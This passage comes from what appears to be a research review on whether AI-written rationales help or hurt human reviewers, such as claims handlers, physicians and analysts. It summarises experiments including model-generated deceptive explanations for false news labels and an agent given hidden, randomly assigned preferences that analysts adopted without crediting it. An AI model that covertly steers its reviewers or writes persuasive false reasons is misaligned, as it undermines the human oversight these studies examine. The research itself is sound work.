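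This theory does not explain the puzzle results well, because there too all the evidence is on the screen and a correct answer is easy to confirm once someone sees the pattern. The effort of checking explains them better. To test a sentence about rotating shapes, the reader has to turn it back into a picture, while a sentence about an argument can be compared directly with the argument. Cohen and colleagues offer much the same explanation in terms of working memory, and it fits the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a path written out as a list of moves did not reduce overreliance. On this view, the effect of a rationale depends on whether the evidence is available and how much work it takes to compare the rationale with it.

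The prompt for the logic questions allows a simpler explanation, though. Students may have done better because they read about all the options. If so, the same kind of text might also help with puzzles or insurance claims, and a one-sided rationale might fail on logic questions. Testing this would require giving both kinds of rationale on both kinds of task.

Participants seem to have judged Theta answer by answer, which fits less well with the theory that people take explanations as a general sign of competence. If they had formed a single overall opinion of Theta, an explanation on one question should have made them more willing to accept an unexplained answer on the next. Instead, within the same session, they accepted right answers less often without an explanation than with one, and 28 of them wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no explanation. They rated right and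 wrong explanations equally, which suggests that they judged each explanation by how it looked.

Contradictions affected the reviewers' responses, so the content of the reasons mattered to them at least somewhat. But the mere presence of a reason may still account for part of the rise in agreement, since none of these experiments included an empty explanation for comparison. The experiments also did not test the effect of ease of reading, because none changed the wording of a rationale while keeping its content the same.

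### Paid strangers, short sessions and frequent errors

These experiments can isolate the effect of a rationale because they leave out most of what surrounds a reviewer at work. Participants in the trivia experiment received $3.75 for about 15 minutes, and those who judged cars received £2.50 for about 17, regardless of how well they did. Of the 22 reliance experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

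It is hard to say which way paying participants a flat fee biases the results. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, suggests that participants may agree with the AI more readily when a wrong decision has no consequences. Under the cost-of-checking theory, a flat fee gives people almost no reason to check, so a professional who would be held responsible for wrongly denying a claim should catch more errors. But a flat-fee experiment may resemble a claims handler's job more than it first appears, because the handler also bears little of the householder's loss, and each check takes time from the rest of the queue.

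Being watched also seems to change behaviour. Before their online experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They checked links in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% online. The tasks differed, so observation is only one possible cause. Still, neither figure shows how often reviewers would check links in their ordinary work, and a 15-minute session cannot show what happens after months of recommendations that are nearly always right.

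The error rates are the biggest obstacle to applying these results to office work. Between a quarter and a half of the recommendations were wrong, because studying rarer errors would have required many more participants or much longer sessions. Many deployed systems make far fewer mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly warns that the figures from a mammography experiment, in which a simulated system was wrong on 12 of 40 cases, cannot be applied directly to practice.

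If the used-car results held for 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 were right, the rationales would add about 42 correct acceptances and lose about two caught errors, so they would appear to help overall. But there is reason to doubt that people would behave the same way when errors are rare. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half when one item in ten was a target. Participants in the used-car study caught about four in ten bad recommendations when one car in four had one, so a handler who sees one in every fifty files could well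 catch a smaller share, with or without a rationale.

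## Experiments that change what the rationale says and how

Comparing a rationale with no rationale shows the effect of giving reasons at all, but not whether that effect comes from the text's facts, length or tone, because readers get all of these together. To separate them, researchers give participants different versions of the text. The results matter to an insurer deciding how to instruct its model, because a prompt can set the rationale's length, tone and openness about doubt.

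### Length

When a language model picks an answer, it also assigns the answer a probability, which users rarely see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with readers' estimates. In the first experiment, 122 US adults each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

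The researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.6. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. The models' probabilities therefore helped identify doubtful answers, but most of that information did not reach readers through the explanations.

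A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Readers were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A claims handler who approves any recommendation that seems likely enough to be right would therefore approve more denials, both good and bad, when given longer rationales of this kind.

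The long explanations contained more argument as well as more words, so the result does not show that padding alone would raise confidence.

### Persuasive tone

A prompt can also make a rationale more or less forceful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted whether people in US census records earned more than a set amount and whether secondary-school students passed a course, and explained each prediction in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases where the prediction was the same in all three styles, and the texts were similar in length and difficulty. Each of 320 participants judged 20 cases, with either one style of rationale or the prediction alone, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

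Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but people followed the AI more often with the neutral rationale than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The increase was weaker with the mildly persuasive version, where it could be due to chance, and tapered off with the extremely persuasive version. Readers may have found the extreme text unconvincing because it included exaggerated and manipulative language. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about text that is forceful but sober.

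Reliance rose but accuracy did not, even though the model was right in about seven cases out of ten. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and this gap seemed to shrink when they also read a rationale. This result therefore needs confirming in a new experiment. A simpler possible explanation is that acceptance rose equally for right and wrong predictions. A rise of five percentage points in both would have increased accuracy by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss.

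Two other exploratory results count against persuasive text. People took much longer to decide after reading the extreme version, even though timing started only once the whole text was on screen. About 23% of people who read either persuasive version were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who read the neutral version or none, though this difference could be due to chance.

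A change from "may" to "clearly" is harder to notice than exaggeration. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on 800 online workers. Each read one moral verdict about an image and a short scenario, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers altered only words that signal certainty. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

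| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, but they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much either way. The error figures appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. Agreement also doesn't measure overreliance here, because moral verdicts have no settled right answer. If the result carries over to claims, a confident tone would not change approval rates. It would matter most when a handler has to vouch for the reasons themselves, for example because the denial letter repeats them.

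### False and faulty reasons

Changing the content of a rationale has clearer effects. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 US adults 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system label it true or false, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. To get explanations for wrong labels, the researchers had the model complete phrases such as "This is false because" for headlines that were true. They kept explanations that stayed on topic and avoided repetition.

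The average ratings below follow from the regression that Danry and colleagues report.

| Headline and label | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The explanations moved readers towards the label in all four cases, and moved them further when the label was wrong. When readers saw wrong labels without explanations, they still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but with explanations they believed false headlines more than true ones.

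Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This could happen even if false reasons are no more convincing, because readers who start out closer to the truth have less room to move toward a correct label than toward a wrong one.

In a parallel test of trivia statements with 610 people, explanations did not measurably strengthen the effect of wrong labels. The labels alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, perhaps because people knew too little to question them. But Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of wrong trivia answers, so their effect may depend on the questions or on how well the model writes.

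Danry and colleagues called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (p = .02), possibly because some readers noticed that the reasons did not support the label. But invalid explanations reduced belief in true headlines about as much as valid ones did, perhaps because it takes less to make people doubt something than to make them believe it.

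A reader who checks the logic carefully can still be misled by a false premise. The rationale for denying the water claim is logically valid, because the exclusion would apply if the damage had come from gradual leakage. The damage had another cause, but the handler could learn this only from the invoice. Skill at careful thinking did not clearly help in the headline experiment either. People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less affected by deceptive explanations, and people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more affected.

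Omissions are especially hard to notice. Park and colleagues planted one of three kinds of flaw in most of their reasoning texts. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Readers also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts. Those who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

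Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models without planting any errors. Another model prompted specifically to look for omissions found 90% of them, but it also raised a false alarm on half of the sound texts.

### Explaining the uncertainty instead of the verdict

A rationale could include a statement of how uncertain the recommendation is. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple version of this by having models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Readers' confidence rose and fell with these statements at every length of explanation. Models that had to sound unsure often added reasons for doubt, so the explanations differed in more than these phrases.

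To simulate a system whose wording matches the probability the model assigns to its answer, the researchers then kept only the responses where the two already agreed. Readers of these responses were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy. They did not answer the exam questions more accurately, though, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

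A claims handler is in a better position, because a warning can prompt the handler to check the file, and if the handler rejects a wrong denial, the only other option is to pay. But this method warns the handler only if the model assigns a low probability to its mistake, and a model that has misread the invoice may assign it a high probability.

Readers also have to notice the warning. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. The experiment looked at two likely causes, indirect phrasing and corrections mixed with agreement. Readers could just as easily miss a remark about the burst joint halfway through a case for denial.

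*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller account of uncertainty. Its 208 participants judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also read an argument for the verdict. Another read an account of which passages agreed or conflicted, and how each affected the system's certainty. The third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

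| What participants read | Used verdict when right | Used verdict when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The uncertainty explanations made no measurable difference to how often people used the verdicts. The gap between the first and second columns is 37 to 39 percentage points in every group, so all groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory or confusing. Every group also saw a certainty percentage, which may have given them some of the same information. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

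The explanations did reduce how much people read. Participants with no explanation were much more likely to open all the documents. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation or a single document often gave people enough to decide, and the stable acceptance rates support this. But if a rationale in a claims office leaves out the plumber's note about the burst joint, a handler who reads the rationale instead of the invoice loses the main chance to find the error.

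These participants also had unusually good conditions for checking. The evidence was only two documents, on the same screen as the verdict, and the written explanations pointed to particular passages in them. In a pilot, people with unlimited time who had to judge the claims themselves often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked people to judge the verdict instead. "Do more research" was also an easy choice for participants because they did not have to do any, whereas a handler who puts off a decision has to deal with the file again later.

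### Perceived and actual usefulness

Developers often judge rationales by how clear, coherent and plausible they are. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether rationales that score well on such measures help a reader with a task. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. These models also wrote the rationales, which explained another program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use.

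The rationales did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, which included estimating how far off a forecast was and predicting how it would change with different inputs. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues swapped in a rationale written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no rationale, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. They conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the increase from the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051).

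In the task closest to review, the researchers corrupted the inputs to some forecasts and asked the models which forecasts were unreliable. The models caught 30% of the corrupted forecasts without a rationale and 15% with one, while the share of sound forecasts they accepted rose from 95.0% to 98.3% with a rationale. The rationales described the corrupted inputs as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in people, but say that only studies with people can show this.

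A small study of people did find a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

High ratings sometimes go to rationales that do help. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law-school logic questions, the model-written rationales that helped students most also got the highest scores for clarity and trust, according to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). But participants in the fact-checking experiment rated arguments for the verdict as more useful than a bare restatement, even though those arguments did not measurably improve their decisions. An office therefore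 can't tell from its handlers' satisfaction with the rationales whether the rationales are improving their decisions.

### Tone and the presence of reasons

Tone seems to matter less than whether the rationale gives reasons and what those reasons are. In the income and student-performance experiment, the neutral rationale was the only one that clearly raised reliance. In the moral scenarios, confident wording did not increase agreement. So an insurer that tells its model to avoid persuasive language should not expect its handlers to catch many more bad denials.

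Wording affects readers much more when it indicates how likely an answer is to be right. A statement that the model is "not sure" lowers readers' confidence, and if such statements track the model's chance of error, they can also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Making every rationale sound cautious would not have this benefit, because handlers would see the same warning on right and wrong recommendations.

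In these experiments, invalid logic and admitted doubt both weakened the effect of a rationale, which does not fit the theory that any reason will do. There is also little support for the idea that people defer to whatever sounds most expert, because more forceful text was no more persuasive. Readers may still take length as a sign of competence, but the longer explanations also gave them more reasons. To separate these effects, researchers would have to lengthen a rationale without adding arguments and measure how many wrong recommendations people then accept.

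## Experiments with physicians and analysts

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the questions they judged, so the results may not apply to professional reviewers. A claims handler who has read hundreds of plumbers' invoices may reject an argument that would convince a layperson. Three recent studies tested professionals, with differing results on how well expertise protects against overreliance. Wrong advice hardly changed the accuracy of primary care physicians, and radiologists rejected most wrong diagnoses in two of three formats, but data analysts usually adopted preferences that researchers had assigned to an AI agent by coin flip.

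### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians. The lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). They received advice from an image classifier, which was right on 10 of the 12.

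Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. The classifier could not generate text, so GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote reasons for whatever the classifier had predicted. These rationales therefore could not have explained how the classifier reached its predictions.

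The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, between people's unaided answers and their answers with the AI's help.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With model-written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

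The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In every row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain, so the formats differed in how far they moved people towards the AI's answer but differed little in how well they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Wrong advice did more harm per photograph than right advice did good, partly because participants were right about 70% of the time on their own and so had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

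With only two possible answers, these changes in accuracy are also changes in acceptance. Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale therefore raised acceptance when right by 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points and acceptance when wrong by 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. The AI was right on 83.3% of the photographs, so the net effect on accuracy was

0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 ≈ 2.9 points.

This matches the difference between the overall gains in the table. Over 1,000 photographs, the rationale would add about 40 right answers where the AI was right and remove about 11 where it was wrong. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right about 57.5% of the time, or 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5). That figure is rough. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra harm from wrong advice at 4.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 9.3.

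Whether the extra right answers justify the extra errors depends on the type of error, since a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment. Across all four formats, AI help improved accuracy mostly on harmless moles. People with AI help were right 75.8% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

The rationales for wrong predictions rarely contained fabrications. They tended to cite real diagnostic criteria that the photograph only partly met. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign. A lay reader can see the asymmetry but cannot tell how much is normal. Lay people also trusted rationales that dermatologists had rated poor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

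### Physicians with the same kinds of advice

The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and entered up to three ranked diagnoses, choosing from a list of 445 diseases or writing their own. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. The bare prediction helped them most (25.8 points) and the written rationale helped least (17.7 points), although a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The order was reversed among lay people.

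Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own training when the AI erred, and they call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall".

Accuracy is a poor measure of resistance to wrong advice on this task, though. The physicians started with few right answers, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If the cases that the AI got wrong were typical, a physician who copied all its mistakes would have lost only about 11 points. Accuracy also misses the overreliance of a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, because the score would not have changed.

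The physicians also often didn't follow the AI when it was right. The AI had the correct diagnosis in 79% of cases, but physicians with its help put that diagnosis first in only about 33%, so they passed over correct advice as a first choice more often than they took it. They were more willing to list it second or third, and the correct diagnosis appeared among their three in about 60% of cases, up from 16%. A physician can add the AI's suggestion this way without giving up their own first choice, which isn't possible for a claims handler who can only approve or change a decision.

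A fairer test of expertise compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of them were also fully deferential, which Xu and colleagues define as getting cases right only where the AI was right. This supports the idea that expertise protects against overreliance, but the definition also counts people as deferential if they know too little to diagnose the two or three cases that the AI got wrong. Some of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect a difference in knowledge more than in deference.

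The rationale did help the physicians in one respect, by making their confidence a much better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 when they had read the rationale and 0.08 when they worked without AI. The rationale strengthened this link even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other formats weakened it in those cases. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist. Lay people's confidence, by contrast, became a worse guide when a rationale supported a wrong prediction.

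### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some answered alone and then saw the advice. Others saw the photograph and the advice together, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Among both the public and physicians, final accuracy was about the same in either order.

More people deferred completely to the advice when it came first. Among the public, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance after accounting for differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the group that read model-written rationales. This figure is uncertain because the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is a difference of three or four people.

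The direction of the result still matters for office review, where reviewers usually see the recommendation first. The physicians' apparent resistance comes from the comparison in which they had already committed to a diagnosis, so it may reflect that commitment as well as their training.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for written explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a collection of teaching cases. Each case had a few lines about the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists wrote their diagnosis as free text.

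Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group of 24 radiologists had no AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

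| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues report separate figures for sound and faulty explanations, so the results are given as ranges. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = .040).

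Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. The figure for the reasoning group also comes from only 92 judgements, made by 23 people on four cases the model got wrong, and the model was wrong on different cases in different groups.

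The higher accuracy must then have come mostly from elsewhere. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own number of correct diagnoses from 15 to 16. If radiologists followed the extra correct diagnosis nine times in ten, it would add as much as 4.5 points to their accuracy, more than half of the 7.2-point gap. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when they saw the reasoning.

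Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. When they controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had a significant advantage (p = .016). But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Controlling for the radiologists' experience and computer skills also weakened the advantage over the diagnosis alone (p = .081). On balance, the study shows that a prompt for reasoning can improve the decisions that radiologists reach with GPT-4, but it does not establish whether reading the reasoning helped anyone catch a mistake.

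In the same study, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time when it was faulty. They rejected most wrong diagnoses whether or not the text explained them well. They seem to have judged the diagnosis itself, presumably by looking at the scan, and paid little attention to the quality of the reasoning.

The list of five was the exception. Its first entry was wrong in seven cases, and radiologists followed it in most of them, even though the correct diagnosis was further down the list in three. This seems to conflict with the law-school logic experiment, where students did best with a rationale that discussed every answer option. One difference is that an exam question always includes the right option, while four of the twenty lists did not contain the right diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named possibilities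 looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of others. That would explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were absent from the list, but not why they missed those that were on it. They may have missed the listed ones because ranking a diagnosis first made it seem more credible.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, just as the classifier outperformed the lay people in the skin experiment. Human review did not improve the system's average accuracy in either study.

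### Analysts and an agent with a random preference

In many professional decisions, two competent people could reasonably choose differently, and there is no evidence to show that a choice is wrong, as a scan can for a diagnosis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts keep control of these decisions when they hand work to an AI agent, and introduces a trial of it. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, is by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who work at or with Anthropic, the company that makes the agent.

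In one experiment, 50 professionals in causal analysis, which estimates the effect of an intervention, received data from a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory programme for its members. They had to estimate the programme's effect and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. They worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs the analysis code.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the task's four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could adjust for differences in output between farms or compare how output changed over time. They could assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or weight each by production.

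A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know it had an assigned preference.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions.

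KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, found that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. Many analysts probably had no view to change at that point. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

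When participants had to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately but gave a less accurate account of where their reasons came from. A manager reading such a justification would struggle to tell an independent judgement from a copied one.

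The agent had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Its preference between extending and ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). An exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. The coin flips for those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This result needs to be replicated because the analysis was unplanned and included only 50 people.

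KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered the plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration protects against choosing an analysis because of how the data turned out, but it protects less when it is late. An effect of 72 points is too large for such a choice to explain, but the late registration is a reason not to read much into the borderline result for the recommendation.

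The trial also lacked a group that was told the agent's preference but not its arguments, so it does not isolate the effect of a rationale. The agent also did the coding, and accepting its option took less work than redirecting it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

Both options were defensible, so nobody accepted a wrong recommendation, and deferring to the agent may have been sensible. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious methodological or coding flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Someone who has watched an agent avoid ordinary errors has some reason to trust its choice of methods too, although skill at coding is no evidence that yield per hectare is the right thing to measure.

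When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Analysts in different organisations who defer to such an agent would tend to make the same choices, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

### What experts can check for themselves

The three studies may differ because experts resist a wrong recommendation when they can check it against their own evidence, and defer when no answer is plainly wrong. The radiologists had the scan, and their decisions tracked whether the diagnosis was right much more closely than whether the argument was sound. The analysts had data compatible with both options. Both the verifiability theory and the cost-of-checking theory would predict this difference.

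*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise, who can recognize invalid solutions, more often broke the problem into parts and inspected the agent's output, but they left some of the task undone.

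The skin experiment is weaker evidence that knowledge matters. Physicians named the right condition first only one time in nine, so they probably had little knowledge to check the AI against. Their reluctance to put even correct diagnoses first looks more like general caution than an ability to tell good advice from bad. The comparison with medical students is better evidence, though it is limited by how Xu and colleagues measured deference.

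An older study, however, suggests that being able to check an answer protects experts only if something prompts them to check. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who examined cases with and without software that detects possible cancers. With the software, the six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers. They had the image and the skill to read it, but they may have relaxed where the software marked nothing, which would be an error of omission.

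The same article supports the other half of the distinction with a study of estate agents, who cannot look up a single correct value for a house. Researchers gave them property listings with manipulated asking prices, which influenced their judgement as strongly as that of students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features and their professional judgement. This looks similar to the way the data analysts did not mention their AI agent.

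IT之家 reports that the agent's influence was not reliably weaker among analysts with more research experience, more education, higher self-rated expertise or lower trust in AI. With 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from any of these. The participants also knew the methods but were new to farming, and an agronomist might have had firm reasons to prefer one measure of yield. KIberblick notes that almost a third of the participants had two years or less of professional experience in analysis.

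None of the three studies gave the same professionals both kinds of question, so differences between the jobs, the people and the software could account for much of the contrast. A better test would put a checkable error and an open judgement in the same file, which is possible in claims work. An experienced handler who opens the invoice and finds the plumber's note about the burst joint will probably reject the denial, however well the rationale reads. If the plumber had left no note and the staining fitted either a slow leak or a sudden one, the handler would have to decide which was likelier, how much weight to give the householder's account and whether the corrosion matters. If handlers behave like the analysts, they will mostly side with the model on each of these points and then write the denial letter believing the reasoning was their own.

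## Experiments on hiring, lending and public decisions

Decisions about job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants involve both facts that a reviewer can look up and judgements that no document can settle. The experiments with physicians and analysts suggest that people resist wrong advice on facts but follow it on judgements. Research on hiring and lending could test this on decisions closer to office review, but most of it gives people only a recommendation or a set of grades. The main exception is a study at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social ventures, where some screeners read model-written rationales and others did not.

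### Screening entries at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries to an MIT Solve competition for health ventures. MIT Solve screens entries before outside judges see them and usually rejects about half at this stage.

Screeners apply five criteria and reject any application that fails at least one. Lane and colleagues class three criteria as objective, such as whether the venture has at least a prototype. They class the other two as subjective, namely whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside judge's time. GPT-4 recommended a pass or a fail on each criterion and wrote a rationale of about 200 words.

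Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with its rationale. All screeners could open the full application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's. Matches in the no-AI column are coincidental, because screeners didn't see the recommendations in that condition.

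| Agreement with GPT-4 | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
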